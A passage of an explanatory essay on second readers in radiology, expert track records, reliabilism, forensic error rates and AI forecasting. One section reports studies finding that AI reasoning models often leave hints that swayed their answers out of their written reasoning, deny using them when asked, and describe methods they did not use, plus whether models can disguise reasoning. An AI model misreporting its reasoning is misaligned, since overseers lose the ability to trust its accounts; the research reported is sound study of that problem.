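Kopans's hospital tried to reduce the time needed for second reading. The first reader took about 90 minutes to read 60 cases, and the second spent about five minutes looking through the same cases for anything the first had missed. Over nine years and 183,585 mammograms, the second readers found 18 more cancers, an increase of 2.5%, and recalled another 0.27% of patients for further tests. That is about 500 extra recalls, or 28 for each extra cancer. At five seconds a case, the second look would have taken about 255 hours, compared with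 roughly 4,600 for a full second reading. The results do not show how many more cancers a full second reading would have found.

### How much a second reader can help

The benefit of a second reader depends on whether the two readers miss the same patients. If each reader misses 30% of the patients who have the disease, and their errors are independent, the two together miss only 9% (30% of 30%).

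Errors are rarely independent, because some tumours are faint enough to fool almost everyone and readers often learn the same habits. Mistakes that two judges tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors. If the correlation between the two readers' misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

With *m* = 0.3 and *ρ* = 0.5, this is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195, or 19.5%. The second reader prevents half as many misses as an independent one would. At a correlation of 1, as with Readers A and B in the invented example, a second reader prevents none.

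A second reader also adds false alarms if either reader can recall a patient. With independent errors, a false alarm rate of 2% becomes 1 − 0.98², or almost 4%. Correlation reduces this harm as well as the benefit:

| Correlation between the readers' errors | Diseased patients both readers miss | Healthy patients at least one reader recalls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 3% |
| 1 | 30% | 2% |

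In a survey of 10,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, an independent second reader would find 21 more cases and raise about 194 more false alarms.

Published results give some idea of how correlated readers' errors are in practice. In a Dutch study of 100 chest X-rays from Geijer and Geijer's review, single readers missed 67% of lung cancers. Pairs of readers working separately missed 54%, but would have missed 45% if their errors had been independent. By the formula, the correlation was about 0.4.

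The correlation may be higher in English breast screening. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, report on 382,490 women whose second reader could not see the first reader's verdict. Screening found 3,355 cancers, and another 768 were interval cancers, which came to light within three years of the screen. Of all 4,123 cancers, the first readers missed 26% and the second readers 22%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about 6%. If neither reader suspected any of the interval cancers, both missed 19%, which implies a correlation of about 0.7. That estimate is probably too high, because a colleague may have overruled a reader who suspected some of these cancers, and others were too small to see or did not yet exist at the time of the screen, so a second reader could not have found them.

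A screening service can try to make its readers' errors less alike. Researchers in England wondered whether two readers who read a batch of mammograms in the same order might both tire towards the end and miss the same cancers. In a randomised trial with more than a million women, they had some second readers use a different order. NIHR Evidence's *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time* reports that readers did not get worse over a batch of around 40 mammograms, since they recalled fewer women as they went on and found just as many cancers. Pairs who read in different orders did not find more cancers, presumably because there was no shared fatigue to remove. Pairing readers with different strengths might work better, and services could use test sets such as PERFORMS to identify readers who miss different cancers.

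### Whether the second reader should see the first verdict

In blinded double reading, the second reader judges the images without knowing what the first reader decided. English screening software can hide the first reader's opinion by displaying the word "Entered" in its place. A second reader who can see the opinion may repeat the first reader's mistake. Marcus Smith called this alliterative error in a 1967 book on radiological error.

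Cooper and colleagues looked for this in the records of 1,119,191 women from 43 English centres. Among women attending their first screen whom the first reader had recalled, the second reader also recalled an estimated 74.7% if the first verdict was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. Among those the first reader had not recalled, seeing the verdict made no difference. Second readers thus seem to have copied some of their colleagues' decisions to recall women, but not their decisions against recall.

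English centres send disagreements to further readers, but most recall a woman without further discussion if both readers want to. At those centres, a second reader who copies a doubtful recall removes the chance for anyone else to reject it. After disagreements had been settled, centres with blinded reading recalled 3.96% of women and the others 4.16%. Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer with blinded reading and 20.6% without it. Both groups of centres found cancer in about the same share of all women screened.

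The centres chose whether to blind the second reader, so other differences between them may explain part of this. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded, although they judged first and so could not have seen the second reader's verdict. The pattern in recalls was similar, however, in the six centres that used both methods.

The Dutch programme produced a different result because it recalled every woman about whom the readers disagreed. In a study that Cooper and colleagues cite, blinded reading found 83.1% of cancers, compared with 75.5% for unblinded reading, but the false alarm rate rose from 2.2% to 2.6% of women screened. Hiding the first verdict finds more cancers and causes more false alarms when nobody reviews disagreements, but when somebody does, its main effect seems to be fewer unnecessary recalls.

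### What to do when the readers disagree

The simplest rule is to recall the patient if either reader is suspicious. It misses the fewest cancers but adds the second reader's false alarms to the first's. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect in 99,013 Dutch screens. A second reader raised cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screens and false alarms from 23.4 to 28.7. That is between six and seven extra false alarms for each extra cancer found.

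Under arbitration, a third reader looks at each disagreement and decides. In a variant called pseudo-arbitration, the third reader judges the images without knowing about the dispute, and that verdict breaks the tie. If all three readers miss 30% of diseased patients and raise false alarms on 2% of healthy ones, and their errors are independent, pseudo-arbitration misses a patient whenever at least two of the three do. The chance of that is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 21.6%. The same calculation gives its false alarm rate:

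| Rule | Diseased patients missed | Healthy patients recalled |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 30% | 2% |
| Either of two readers can recall | 9% | 4% |
| Third reader settles disagreements | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Both readers must agree to recall | 51% | 0.04% |

A third reader can thus reduce both kinds of error below those of a single reader, whereas the other two rules reduce one kind but increase the other. The improvement would be smaller if readers tended to make the same mistakes. True arbitration could do better than these figures, because an arbitrator who knows that colleagues disagree may look more carefully. In a 1978 experiment, researchers combined eight radiologists' independent readings of 100 chest X-rays in various ways. Pseudo-arbitration was the most effective overall and reduced errors by 37%.

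Alternatively, the two readers can discuss the case until they reach a consensus. Arithmetic cannot predict the result, because it depends on who persuades whom. The Dutch study of chest X-rays compared both ways of using two readers:

| | Lung cancers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 33% | 8% |
| Two independent readers, either can report cancer | 46% | 13% |
| Two readers in consensus | 37% | 8% |

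Discussion kept false alarms down but missed most of the extra cancers. The study used only 100 X-rays, so the differences are uncertain. In a larger Irish study of breast screening, consensus review reduced recalls without affecting cancer detection, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?*. About 9% of the cancers found over five years had gone through the review, so a programme that dismissed disputed cases would have missed them.

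### Results from English breast screening

The best evidence on double reading with arbitration comes from a year of routine records for 805,206 women at 33 English centres. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, compared the decisions at each stage:

| | Women recalled |
|---|---|
| By the first reader | 4.76% |
| By either reader | 6.19% |
| After arbitration | 4.08% |

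The centres found 7,055 cancers, 627 of which only the second reader had detected. Double reading with arbitration also recalled about 5,400 fewer women than following the first reader's decisions would have. The calculation for three readers predicts both the extra detections and the fewer recalls.

The comparison may overstate the benefit of double reading, because the first readers knew that a colleague would check their work. If they had been reading alone, they might have taken more care or recalled more women. The second readers also seem to have been better than the first, perhaps because senior staff more often read second. In Cooper and colleagues' blinded group, all the readers together found 9% more cancers than the first readers alone, but only 4% more than the second readers alone. A centre that switched to single reading would presumably keep its best readers, so the figure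 of 627 may overstate how many cancers it would miss. It would still lose the benefit of arbitration, which lowered the recall rate from the blinded second readers' 4.73% to 3.96%.

It is also unclear how many of the extra cancers needed to be found. The invasive cancers that only the second reader saw averaged 14.2 millimetres across, compared with 16.7 for the others, and tended to be lower grade, meaning their cells looked less aggressive. About 31% of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, compared with 22% of the rest. Finding a small cancer early may save a woman's life, but some small or slow-growing cancers would never have harmed her, and treating those is itself harmful. Yee notes in *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* that researchers still disagree about how much the extra cancers matter.

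The European Commission's review found no studies that compared deaths from breast cancer between single and double reading, which would be the most useful measure. It estimated that, per 100,000 mammograms, double reading with consensus or arbitration found 37 more cancers and led to 48 fewer interval cancers. The effect on false alarms was uncertain. One set of studies suggested 443 more per 100,000 mammograms, though its margin of error included a small decrease, and another set suggested fewer. Most of the studies used film, which digital images have since replaced. Ten members of the review's panel called the benefits small and nine called them moderate, and the panel made only a conditional recommendation.

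### Whether the hours are well spent

Double reading takes time that radiologists could spend on other patients. The European Commission puts the average reading time at 33 to 48 seconds per mammogram. At that speed, the second readings in the English study would have taken 7,400 to 10,700 hours, or 12 to 17 hours for each extra cancer, not counting arbitration. But the second readings also helped to avoid about 5,400 recalls, each of which would have meant an appointment and further tests. That is 1.4 to 2 hours of reading for each recall avoided, so in England the second readers may have saved much of the time they used.

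Programmes in which double reading doesn't save on recalls have fewer savings to offset its cost. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* (Posso, Carles and colleagues, 2016) compared the two methods using data from 28,636 Spanish women. Double reading found 148 cancers and single reading 137, and the difference in detection rates was not statistically significant. Each additional cancer detected cost €16,684, according to Applied Radiology's *Mammography*. Posso and colleagues later reviewed other studies of digital mammograms and called the evidence of benefit "scarce", according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Double reading mammograms*. Double reading found 8% more cancers in their own study, close to the English gain over the first reader, but the study was too small to establish a difference of that size, so it does not show that the second reader was useless.

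The case for double reading every image is weaker outside screening. Geijer and Geijer reviewed 46 studies of ordinary hospital work, where most patients already have symptoms. The share of cases with a significant discrepancy ranged from 0.4% to 22%, depending on the setting. Many discrepancies made no difference to the patient. In one study of CT scans (detailed cross-sectional X-rays) of 512 injured patients, the second reader disagreed with the original report in 30% of cases, but this changed care for only 2.3% of patients. In Norway, where radiologists double-read about a third of all examinations, this took an estimated 20 to 25% of their working hours.

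Geijer and Geijer suggest that departments might do better to double-read only high-risk types of examination, or to send images straight to a specialist in that part of the body. In studies, specialists who reread general radiologists' reports often changed them. However, most of these studies treated the specialist's opinion as the true answer, so every disagreement counted as the first reader's error. In the few where a final diagnosis was available for comparison, the specialist was usually right. In one study of children's images, the second interpretation was more accurate in 90% of such cases.

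Departments that double-read only some images have to decide which ones. In two Norwegian studies of about 1,000 CT scans each, the first reader chose which scans a colleague should check. The colleague made clinically important changes to 14% of the reports on abdominal scans and 9% of those on chest scans, so the first readers may have been good at recognising difficult cases. But a radiologist who has overlooked a tumour may think the scan is easy and see no reason to ask for help. Nobody reread the scans that the first readers were confident about, so the studies could not show how many tumours were missed in those scans. Posso's group proposed criteria that depend less on the first reader's confidence, such as dense breast tissue, which makes tumours harder to see, or the lack of an earlier mammogram for comparison.

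## Whether a track record can replace reasons

Practice makes some people expert and leaves others no better than beginners. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that psychologists disagreed about experts because they had studied different occupations. Researchers on decision making had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, whereas researchers on thinking had mostly studied experts in fields such as physics, where the material does not change while the expert studies it.

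In the studies Shanteau reviewed, livestock judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and chess masters showed expertise. Experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors did some parts of their jobs well and others badly.

### Two conditions for skill

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein began with opposite experiences of expert judgment. In the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Klein studied fire commanders, who usually thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out, and did not need to consider another.

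Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree, but in their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* they set out two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, which are observable things that have a stable relationship with what happens next. The expert must also have a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback. The expert doesn't need to be able to name the cues. The environment doesn't have to be fully predictable either, since good poker players win more often without winning every hand.

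Chick sexers meet both conditions, since the shape of the bead is a valid cue and dissection gives quick feedback. Forecasters meet both when they predict tomorrow's rain, but Kahneman and Klein note that they do less well with hail. Shanteau thought that experts are more likely to develop skill when the material they judge doesn't change. The atmosphere changes constantly, so the skill of rain forecasters suggests that good feedback can make up for changing material.

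According to CogSci Summaries' account of a 1991 review by Colin Camerer and Eric Johnson, full-time radiologists were no better than advanced medical students at detecting lesions in abnormal lungs. This may be partly because radiologists, though they have valid cues, get poor feedback on the tumours they miss. Wine judges who award medals have neither valid cues nor feedback in the usual sense, because there is no later event for their cues to predict.

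So the same person can be an expert at one task and not at a similar one. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the rule. It encourages overconfidence. For example, a financial analyst who is good at judging companies may feel equally sure about whether the companies' shares are underpriced. Confidence depends largely on how consistent the evidence is, so weak evidence that repeats the same information can make someone very sure.

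Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who had frequent intuitions about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. His record of predictions would have looked excellent. Even good opportunities to learn don't guarantee skill. Baseball scouts had such opportunities and still gave too much weight to players' looks. An institution can use the two conditions to judge where to expect skill, but it still has to test the people it employs.

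A written formula often does better than an expert when cues are weak. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He worked out how much weight each clinician seemed to give each of the test's 11 scales, and used the resulting formulas to judge new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. They added no knowledge, but unlike the clinicians, they always gave the same answer for the same scores. A later review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, found formulas ahead in 63, experts ahead in eight, and no difference in 65.

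### The chicken sexer in philosophy

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether someone who is reliably right, but cannot say why, has knowledge. Reliabilists say they do. In 1979 Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if the process that produced it mostly produces true beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), he left the required share of true beliefs vague, though it must be well above half. Perception and memory meet this standard, unlike wishful thinking. Chicken sexers became the stock example because they seem to know a chick's sex without having reasons.

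Laurence BonJour challenged reliabilism in 1980 with an imaginary clairvoyant named Norman. Norman's power is perfectly reliable, but he has no evidence that he has it or that such powers exist. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York City, and he is right. BonJour thought Norman's belief was unjustified, although reliabilism seems to imply that it was justified.

*On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* recounts Keith Lehrer's thought experiment in which a surgeon implants a tiny thermometer and computer in Mr Truetemp's head, causing him to think of the correct temperature. Truetemp doesn't know about the device and has no idea why these thoughts occur to him. Lehrer held that Truetemp has accurate information but does not know the temperature, because he has no reason to think the information is accurate.

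Reliabilists have several answers. Goldman later suggested that people keep mental lists of processes they have found reliable or unreliable, and that Norman's power too closely resembles those on the unreliable list. Jack Lyons added the requirement that the ability come from learning and innate constraints, which would exclude one that appeared overnight. A third response accepts both sides by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7* explains in Ernest Sosa's terms that Truetemp could have "animal knowledge", as a dog might, without "reflective knowledge", which requires some grasp of why one's belief is likely to be true.

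Neither Norman nor Truetemp has a track record. If Truetemp checked his thoughts about the temperature against a thermometer for a month and found that they matched, he would have an excellent reason to trust them, even if he never found out about the implant. A professional chick sexer already has such a reason, because hatcheries count errors. The two stories are therefore good arguments against trusting an untested judge, but they do little to undermine trust in one with a long record of checked judgments.

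In *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism* (1998), Robert Brandom accepted that a chicken sexer can know a chick's sex without being able to give reasons. But he argued that calling the sexer reliable means endorsing an inference from "the sexer says it is male" to "it is male". The hatchery manager who relies on the sexer makes that inference, so the manager, rather than the sexer, has to be able to defend it, and can do so with the sexer's results. Brandom added that not all knowledge could work this way. If nobody could give or assess reasons, people would respond to their surroundings as thermometers do, and nobody could judge whether anyone else was reliable.

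Brandom also thought that reliability depends on which cases one counts. In an example he took from Goldman, a driver sees a real barn in a county full of fake barn fronts. The driver's eyesight is unreliable for identifying barns in that county but may be reliable across the state, and Brandom saw no objective way to choose between county and state. In *Inferentialism and knowledge*, however, Zalabardo (2017) argues that this problem does not affect a theory that uses conditional probabilities to define how well a belief tracks the truth.

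An institution that relies on a track record must decide which past cases to count. A hospital deciding whether to trust a radiologist with a patient who has dense breasts could use the radiologist's results for all patients or only for patients with dense breasts. The narrower group is more relevant but contains fewer cases, so chance affects the results more. The hospital must also decide how far back to go, since radiologists and their equipment change.

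A track record is worthless, however, if it depends on the expert's own word. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time the gauge reads "full", she takes the tank to be full and counts the reading as correct, and she concludes that the gauge is always right. Her method could never have shown the gauge to be wrong. A hospital would make the same mistake if it marked its senior radiologist's readings against an answer key written by that radiologist.

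### How a novice can choose between experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) later took up the practical problem of an outsider who hears two experts contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence the outsider might use: the experts' arguments, the views of other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of bias, and past track records.

The experts' arguments are of limited help, because an outsider usually cannot judge the premises or how well they support the conclusion. If one expert answers every objection and the other cannot, that is some evidence that the first knows more, but a skilled debater or a well-coached witness may also seem to win. An outsider can more easily check the experts' interests. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

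Counting heads can mislead too. Suppose that two experts are each right 80% of the time about some yes-or-no question, and an outsider starts at 50%. The first expert's "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and raises the probability to 80%. If the second expert also says yes, the odds rise by a further factor of

P(second says yes | first says yes, and it is true) / P(second says yes | first says yes, and it is false)

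How much a second expert's agreement adds depends on how much more likely he is to agree when the first expert is right than when the first is wrong. If he reached the answer independently, the ratio of these two probabilities is 4, as it was for the first expert, and the probability that the answer is right becomes 94%. If he always repeats the first expert, both probabilities are 1 and his agreement adds nothing. Goldman shows that even a follower who only sometimes agrees adds nothing if he is as likely to go along with the first expert's mistakes as with the correct answers.

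Goldman thought track records might be the best of the five kinds of evidence. Most people today cannot work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Outsiders can check many such predictions without becoming astronomers. They may not share the expert's reasons, but correct predictions give them reason to believe the expert has good ones. Once they have checked a few experts, they can rely on those experts to judge others they cannot check themselves.

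Often, though, nobody has kept the record. Goldman points out that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to investigate how often each expert witness has been right.

### Black-box tests of forensic examiners

Jurors often have to rely on fingerprint examiners, who decide by eye whether a smudged print from a crime scene came from a particular person. Examiners can point to matching details, but there is no fixed rule for how many are enough. In 2004 FBI examiners wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Colleagues who checked the match agreed with it, as did a court-appointed expert. An official inquiry later found that the examiners had partly reasoned backwards, seeing details in the smudged print because they had already seen them in Mayfield's.

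In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology proposed a way to assess such methods. When a method depends on human judgment, the council said, researchers should treat the examiner as a black box. They should give many examiners many pairs of samples with known answers and count the errors. In the council's view, experience, certification and good professional practice could not substitute for this evidence. The Department of Justice declined to adopt the council's recommendations on which evidence courts should admit.

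The council relied heavily on a 2011 study by Bradford Ulery and colleagues, conducted with the FBI's involvement. The researchers gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons of prints from different people, and wrongly ruled one out in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same person. Only five examiners declared a false match, but 85% wrongly ruled out a match at least once. No two examiners declared the same false match, so a second examiner working independently would have caught them all. But the examiners were volunteers who knew they were being tested, so they may have been more careful than usual or better than their colleagues.

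The error rates depend on how one counts "inconclusive" answers. Of 4,083 comparisons of fingerprints from different people, examiners called six a match and 455 inconclusive. In a 2014 study by the Ames Laboratory in Iowa, firearms examiners compared cartridge cases from different guns 2,178 times and gave 22 false matches and 735 inconclusive answers.

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Fingerprint error rate | Firearms error rate |
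|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Leave them out | 0.17% | 1.5% |
| Count them as errors | 11.3% | 34.8% |

The psychologists Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that an inconclusive answer can be an error, for example when the sample contains enough information to decide. If inconclusive answers never counted as errors, an examiner could get a perfect score by calling every difficult pair inconclusive. Hal Arkes and Jonathan Koehler replied that an examiner who declines to decide has not asserted anything false. They seem right about the meaning of "error", but the first row of the table is still not a good guide to an examiner's skill, because an examiner who never decided anything would have an error rate of 0%.

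Reporting how often examiners gave each of the three answers, for same-gun pairs and for different-gun pairs, is more useful. In the Ames study, examiners called about 1% of cartridge-case pairs from the same gun inconclusive, compared with 34% of pairs from different guns, so an inconclusive answer there was strong evidence that the guns were different. A jury that heard only the word "inconclusive" would probably not realise that it favoured the defendant.

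### Why people misreport their own reasons

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often cannot accurately describe how they reach their judgments. The title reverses Polanyi's remark that we can know more than we can tell. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, courts and hospitals cannot always check experts by asking them to explain their judgments.

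In one study, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and when the researchers suggested it, almost all denied that it had influenced them. In another study, students who had memorised the words "ocean" and "moon" were about twice as likely as those who had not to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They tended to explain that Tide was the best-known brand or that they liked the box.

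Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with general theories about why people do such things. Observers who were only told about an experiment tended to give the same explanations as the participants, which suggests that the participants had no special access to the causes. But in the stocking experiment, each shopper saw the stockings only once, in one order, and could hardly have noticed an effect of position that appears only when many shoppers' choices are combined. The study is better evidence that people invent reasons than that they can never observe their own thinking.

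Careful questioning can sometimes identify some of the cues an expert uses. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby had a serious infection before blood tests showed it, but could not at first explain how. By asking about particular cases, researchers identified a range of cues, some of which had not appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which the researchers used to train beginners. The nurses' accounts were valuable because others could test the cues.

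### Whether AI models report their reasons accurately

Many AI models now write out a line of reasoning before they answer. Researchers can test these accounts more thoroughly than Nisbett and Wilson could test their shoppers' explanations, because they can ask a model the same question many times and change one detail.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

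Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, and wrote a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The low figure does not contradict Chen's, because a model may rarely contradict itself on ordinary questions and still leave out a hint that influenced it.

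In early 2026 William Walden extended Chen's experiment by asking models directly about unusual content in the prompt. The models often denied using hints that had changed their answers, even when the instructions allowed it. The shoppers had similarly denied that position affected their choice when Nisbett and Wilson suggested it.

Researchers can also compare a model's explanation with its internal steps. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of steps estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add the numbers but was not the method it had used.

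Written reasoning is more informative when a model needs it to reach the answer. The evaluation group METR reported in August 2025 that when models had to do complicated work to use a hint, they almost always wrote out that work in their reasoning. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) tested whether models could follow instructions about how to reason, such as avoiding a particular word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed these instructions 2.7% of the time in its reasoning, compared with 61.9% in its final answers. So models of that generation would probably have struggled to disguise their reasoning on request, although this may change.

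A reader who wants to know what caused an answer should therefore give more weight to reasoning the model needed to reach it. For some purposes the cause does not matter. Anyone with the training can check a mathematical proof line by line, and a doctor can check whether a scan shows the fracture that an AI system has pointed out. Such reasons are equally useful however the system reached its conclusion, because they lead to something the reader can verify.

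### Accuracy and explanation in medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should not reject accurate AI systems merely because nobody can explain them. Doctors often use treatments that nobody can fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding how it works. Theories about how diseases work have often turned out to be wrong, and treatments that made sense in theory have harmed patients. London therefore thought that evidence of a system's accuracy in its intended use should count for more than an explanation of how it works.

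Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) reached a similar view from reliabilism. They argued that people can be justified in trusting an opaque system if they have good grounds for thinking it reliable. Such grounds include tests against known results, checks that small changes do not upset the system, a history of successful use and the judgment of experts who built or examined it. The people relying on the system have these grounds themselves, as Brandom would have required. Durán and Jongsma added that a reliable result does not by itself justify acting on it, because a doctor must still consider what the patient wants and what harm a mistake would do.

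The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin took the opposite side in a 2019 paper, arguing that people should make important decisions with models simple enough to understand. She said this is often possible without losing accuracy when the data consist of meaningful items such as age or blood pressure. In data from Florida, a short list of rules using only age, sex and number of past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system whose formula is secret. Goldberg's formulas had likewise shown that a simple rule can match or beat a more complicated way of judging. The argument is harder to apply to X-rays, where a single pixel means nothing by itself, though Rudin's group has built systems that compare parts of an image with typical examples.

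Rudin also objected to adding a separate explanation to an opaque model. If the explanation always matched the model, people could use it instead of the model. Otherwise, the explanation would sometimes be wrong, and users would not know when.

Reading a model's rules can reveal a mistake that its accuracy score does not show. In the 1990s, researchers were training programs to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. One program, which produced readable rules, had learned that asthma lowered the risk. Asthmatic patients in the records had died less often because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, so a system that sent them home would have endangered them. The researchers decided not to use the most accurate program, a neural network, because nobody could read it to check whether it had learned the same rule or a similar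 one they had not thought of.

Testing the network on more patients from the same hospitals would not have helped, because those patients had received the same special care. As with the typhoid doctor, the expert's surroundings had shaped the results. The network's record of predicting deaths under existing care therefore did not show how well it could decide who needed care. London's approach could still deal with the problem, but only if researchers tested the system for the decision it was meant to inform, for example in a carefully monitored trial.

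Explanations may also fail to help the people who receive them. In a 2023 experiment, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI model, and by 9.1 points when they also saw heat maps of what had influenced the predictions. The difference between the two was not statistically significant. The clinicians should have been able to tell from the heat maps that the model was relying on the wrong things, but most seem not to have noticed or not to have known what to make of it.

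Patients may want reasons so that they can show when a judgment about them is wrong. A system that is right about 95% of patients may still be wrong about a particular one, and its accuracy does not help that patient show the error. A similar problem arose in 2016, when New York's parole board denied parole to Glenn Rodríguez, who had an excellent record in prison but a high COMPAS risk score. He found that someone had answered a question on his form incorrectly, but he could not show how much the error had mattered because the company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret.

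The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients should be able to contest an AI diagnosis, and to find out what data about them the system used, how it might be biased, how well it performs, and how the work was divided between the system and the doctors. A hospital could provide most of this information even if nobody can explain how the system reaches its diagnoses. It could also correct a wrong entry and run the system again to see whether the diagnosis changed. The same kind of test would have told Rodríguez what he wanted to know about his score.

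## Scoring AI systems on forecasts and stated confidence

Weather services learned how far to trust human forecasters by comparing a few hundred of their rain probabilities with measured rainfall. They now check machine-learned weather models in much the same way, though the developers usually cannot explain why a model made a particular forecast. Of all the uses of AI, this one is closest to the human case, because both kinds of forecast can be scored against the same weather.

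A physics-based weather model calculates how the atmosphere will change from equations for motion, heat and moisture. A machine-learned model instead learns from decades of past weather how the atmosphere usually changes over a few hours. It might predict the next six hours, then use that prediction as the starting point for the six after that, and so on for ten days or more.

### How weather centres tested the new models

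The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs what many meteorologists regard as the best physics-based global weather model. It also has a machine-learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). The developers trained AIFS on weather data up to 2022, then compared its forecasts for 2023 with the actual weather (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025, *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*).

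In a hindcast, meteorologists give a model the data for a past date, let it forecast the following days, and check the result against the records. AIFS takes about two and a half minutes on one chip to produce a ten-day forecast, so it can make two forecasts for every day of a year in about 30 hours, while a human forecaster would need the full year.

A hindcast is a fair test only if the test year lies outside the model's training data. The starting data can also give a model an unfair advantage. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* that meteorologists compile the best reconstructions of past weather afterwards, and may include observations that nobody had when the forecast was due. If developers try many versions on the same test year and keep the best one, its score will also be partly due to luck.

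Live forecasts avoid these problems. ECMWF ran AIFS four times a day from October 2023 and published the results. The test version sometimes forecast negative rainfall, or more rain from showers than total rain. It also predicted drizzle too often and heavy rain too rarely. The developers changed the model to prevent impossible amounts, which improved its rain forecasts generally. ECMWF made AIFS an official product on 25 February 2025 and runs it alongside its physics-based model (ECMWF 2025). Live use still revealed a fault in the rain forecasts, and ECMWF released a corrected version that August.

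According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the AI model AIFS had errors 5 to 15% lower than the physics-based model for most variables. It was much better at predicting where tropical cyclones would go but tended to underestimate their strength. ECMWF kept the physics-based model, partly because its 9 km grid shows more local detail than AIFS's 31 km grid.

In July 2025 ECMWF added a version of its AI weather model that gives probabilities. It produces an ensemble of about 50 different forecasts for the same days, and the share of them in which it rains serves as the chance of rain. The developers trained it on a proper score that extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to quantities such as temperature (Lang and Magnusson 2025, *AIFS ENS becomes operational*). The training therefore applies the incentive that Brier wanted to give human forecasters,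 without the pressure to please the public that they can face.

Lang and Magnusson compared the two ensembles over the year from March 2024, after the training data ended. The machine-learned ensemble was up to 25% better for conditions in the upper air, but the physics-based one was better for wind speeds at weather stations. For the first few days ahead, the machine-learned ensemble could look worse when the researchers checked it against ECMWF's own estimate of the weather, which comes partly from the physics-based model, but this deficit disappeared when they checked it against weather stations and balloons.

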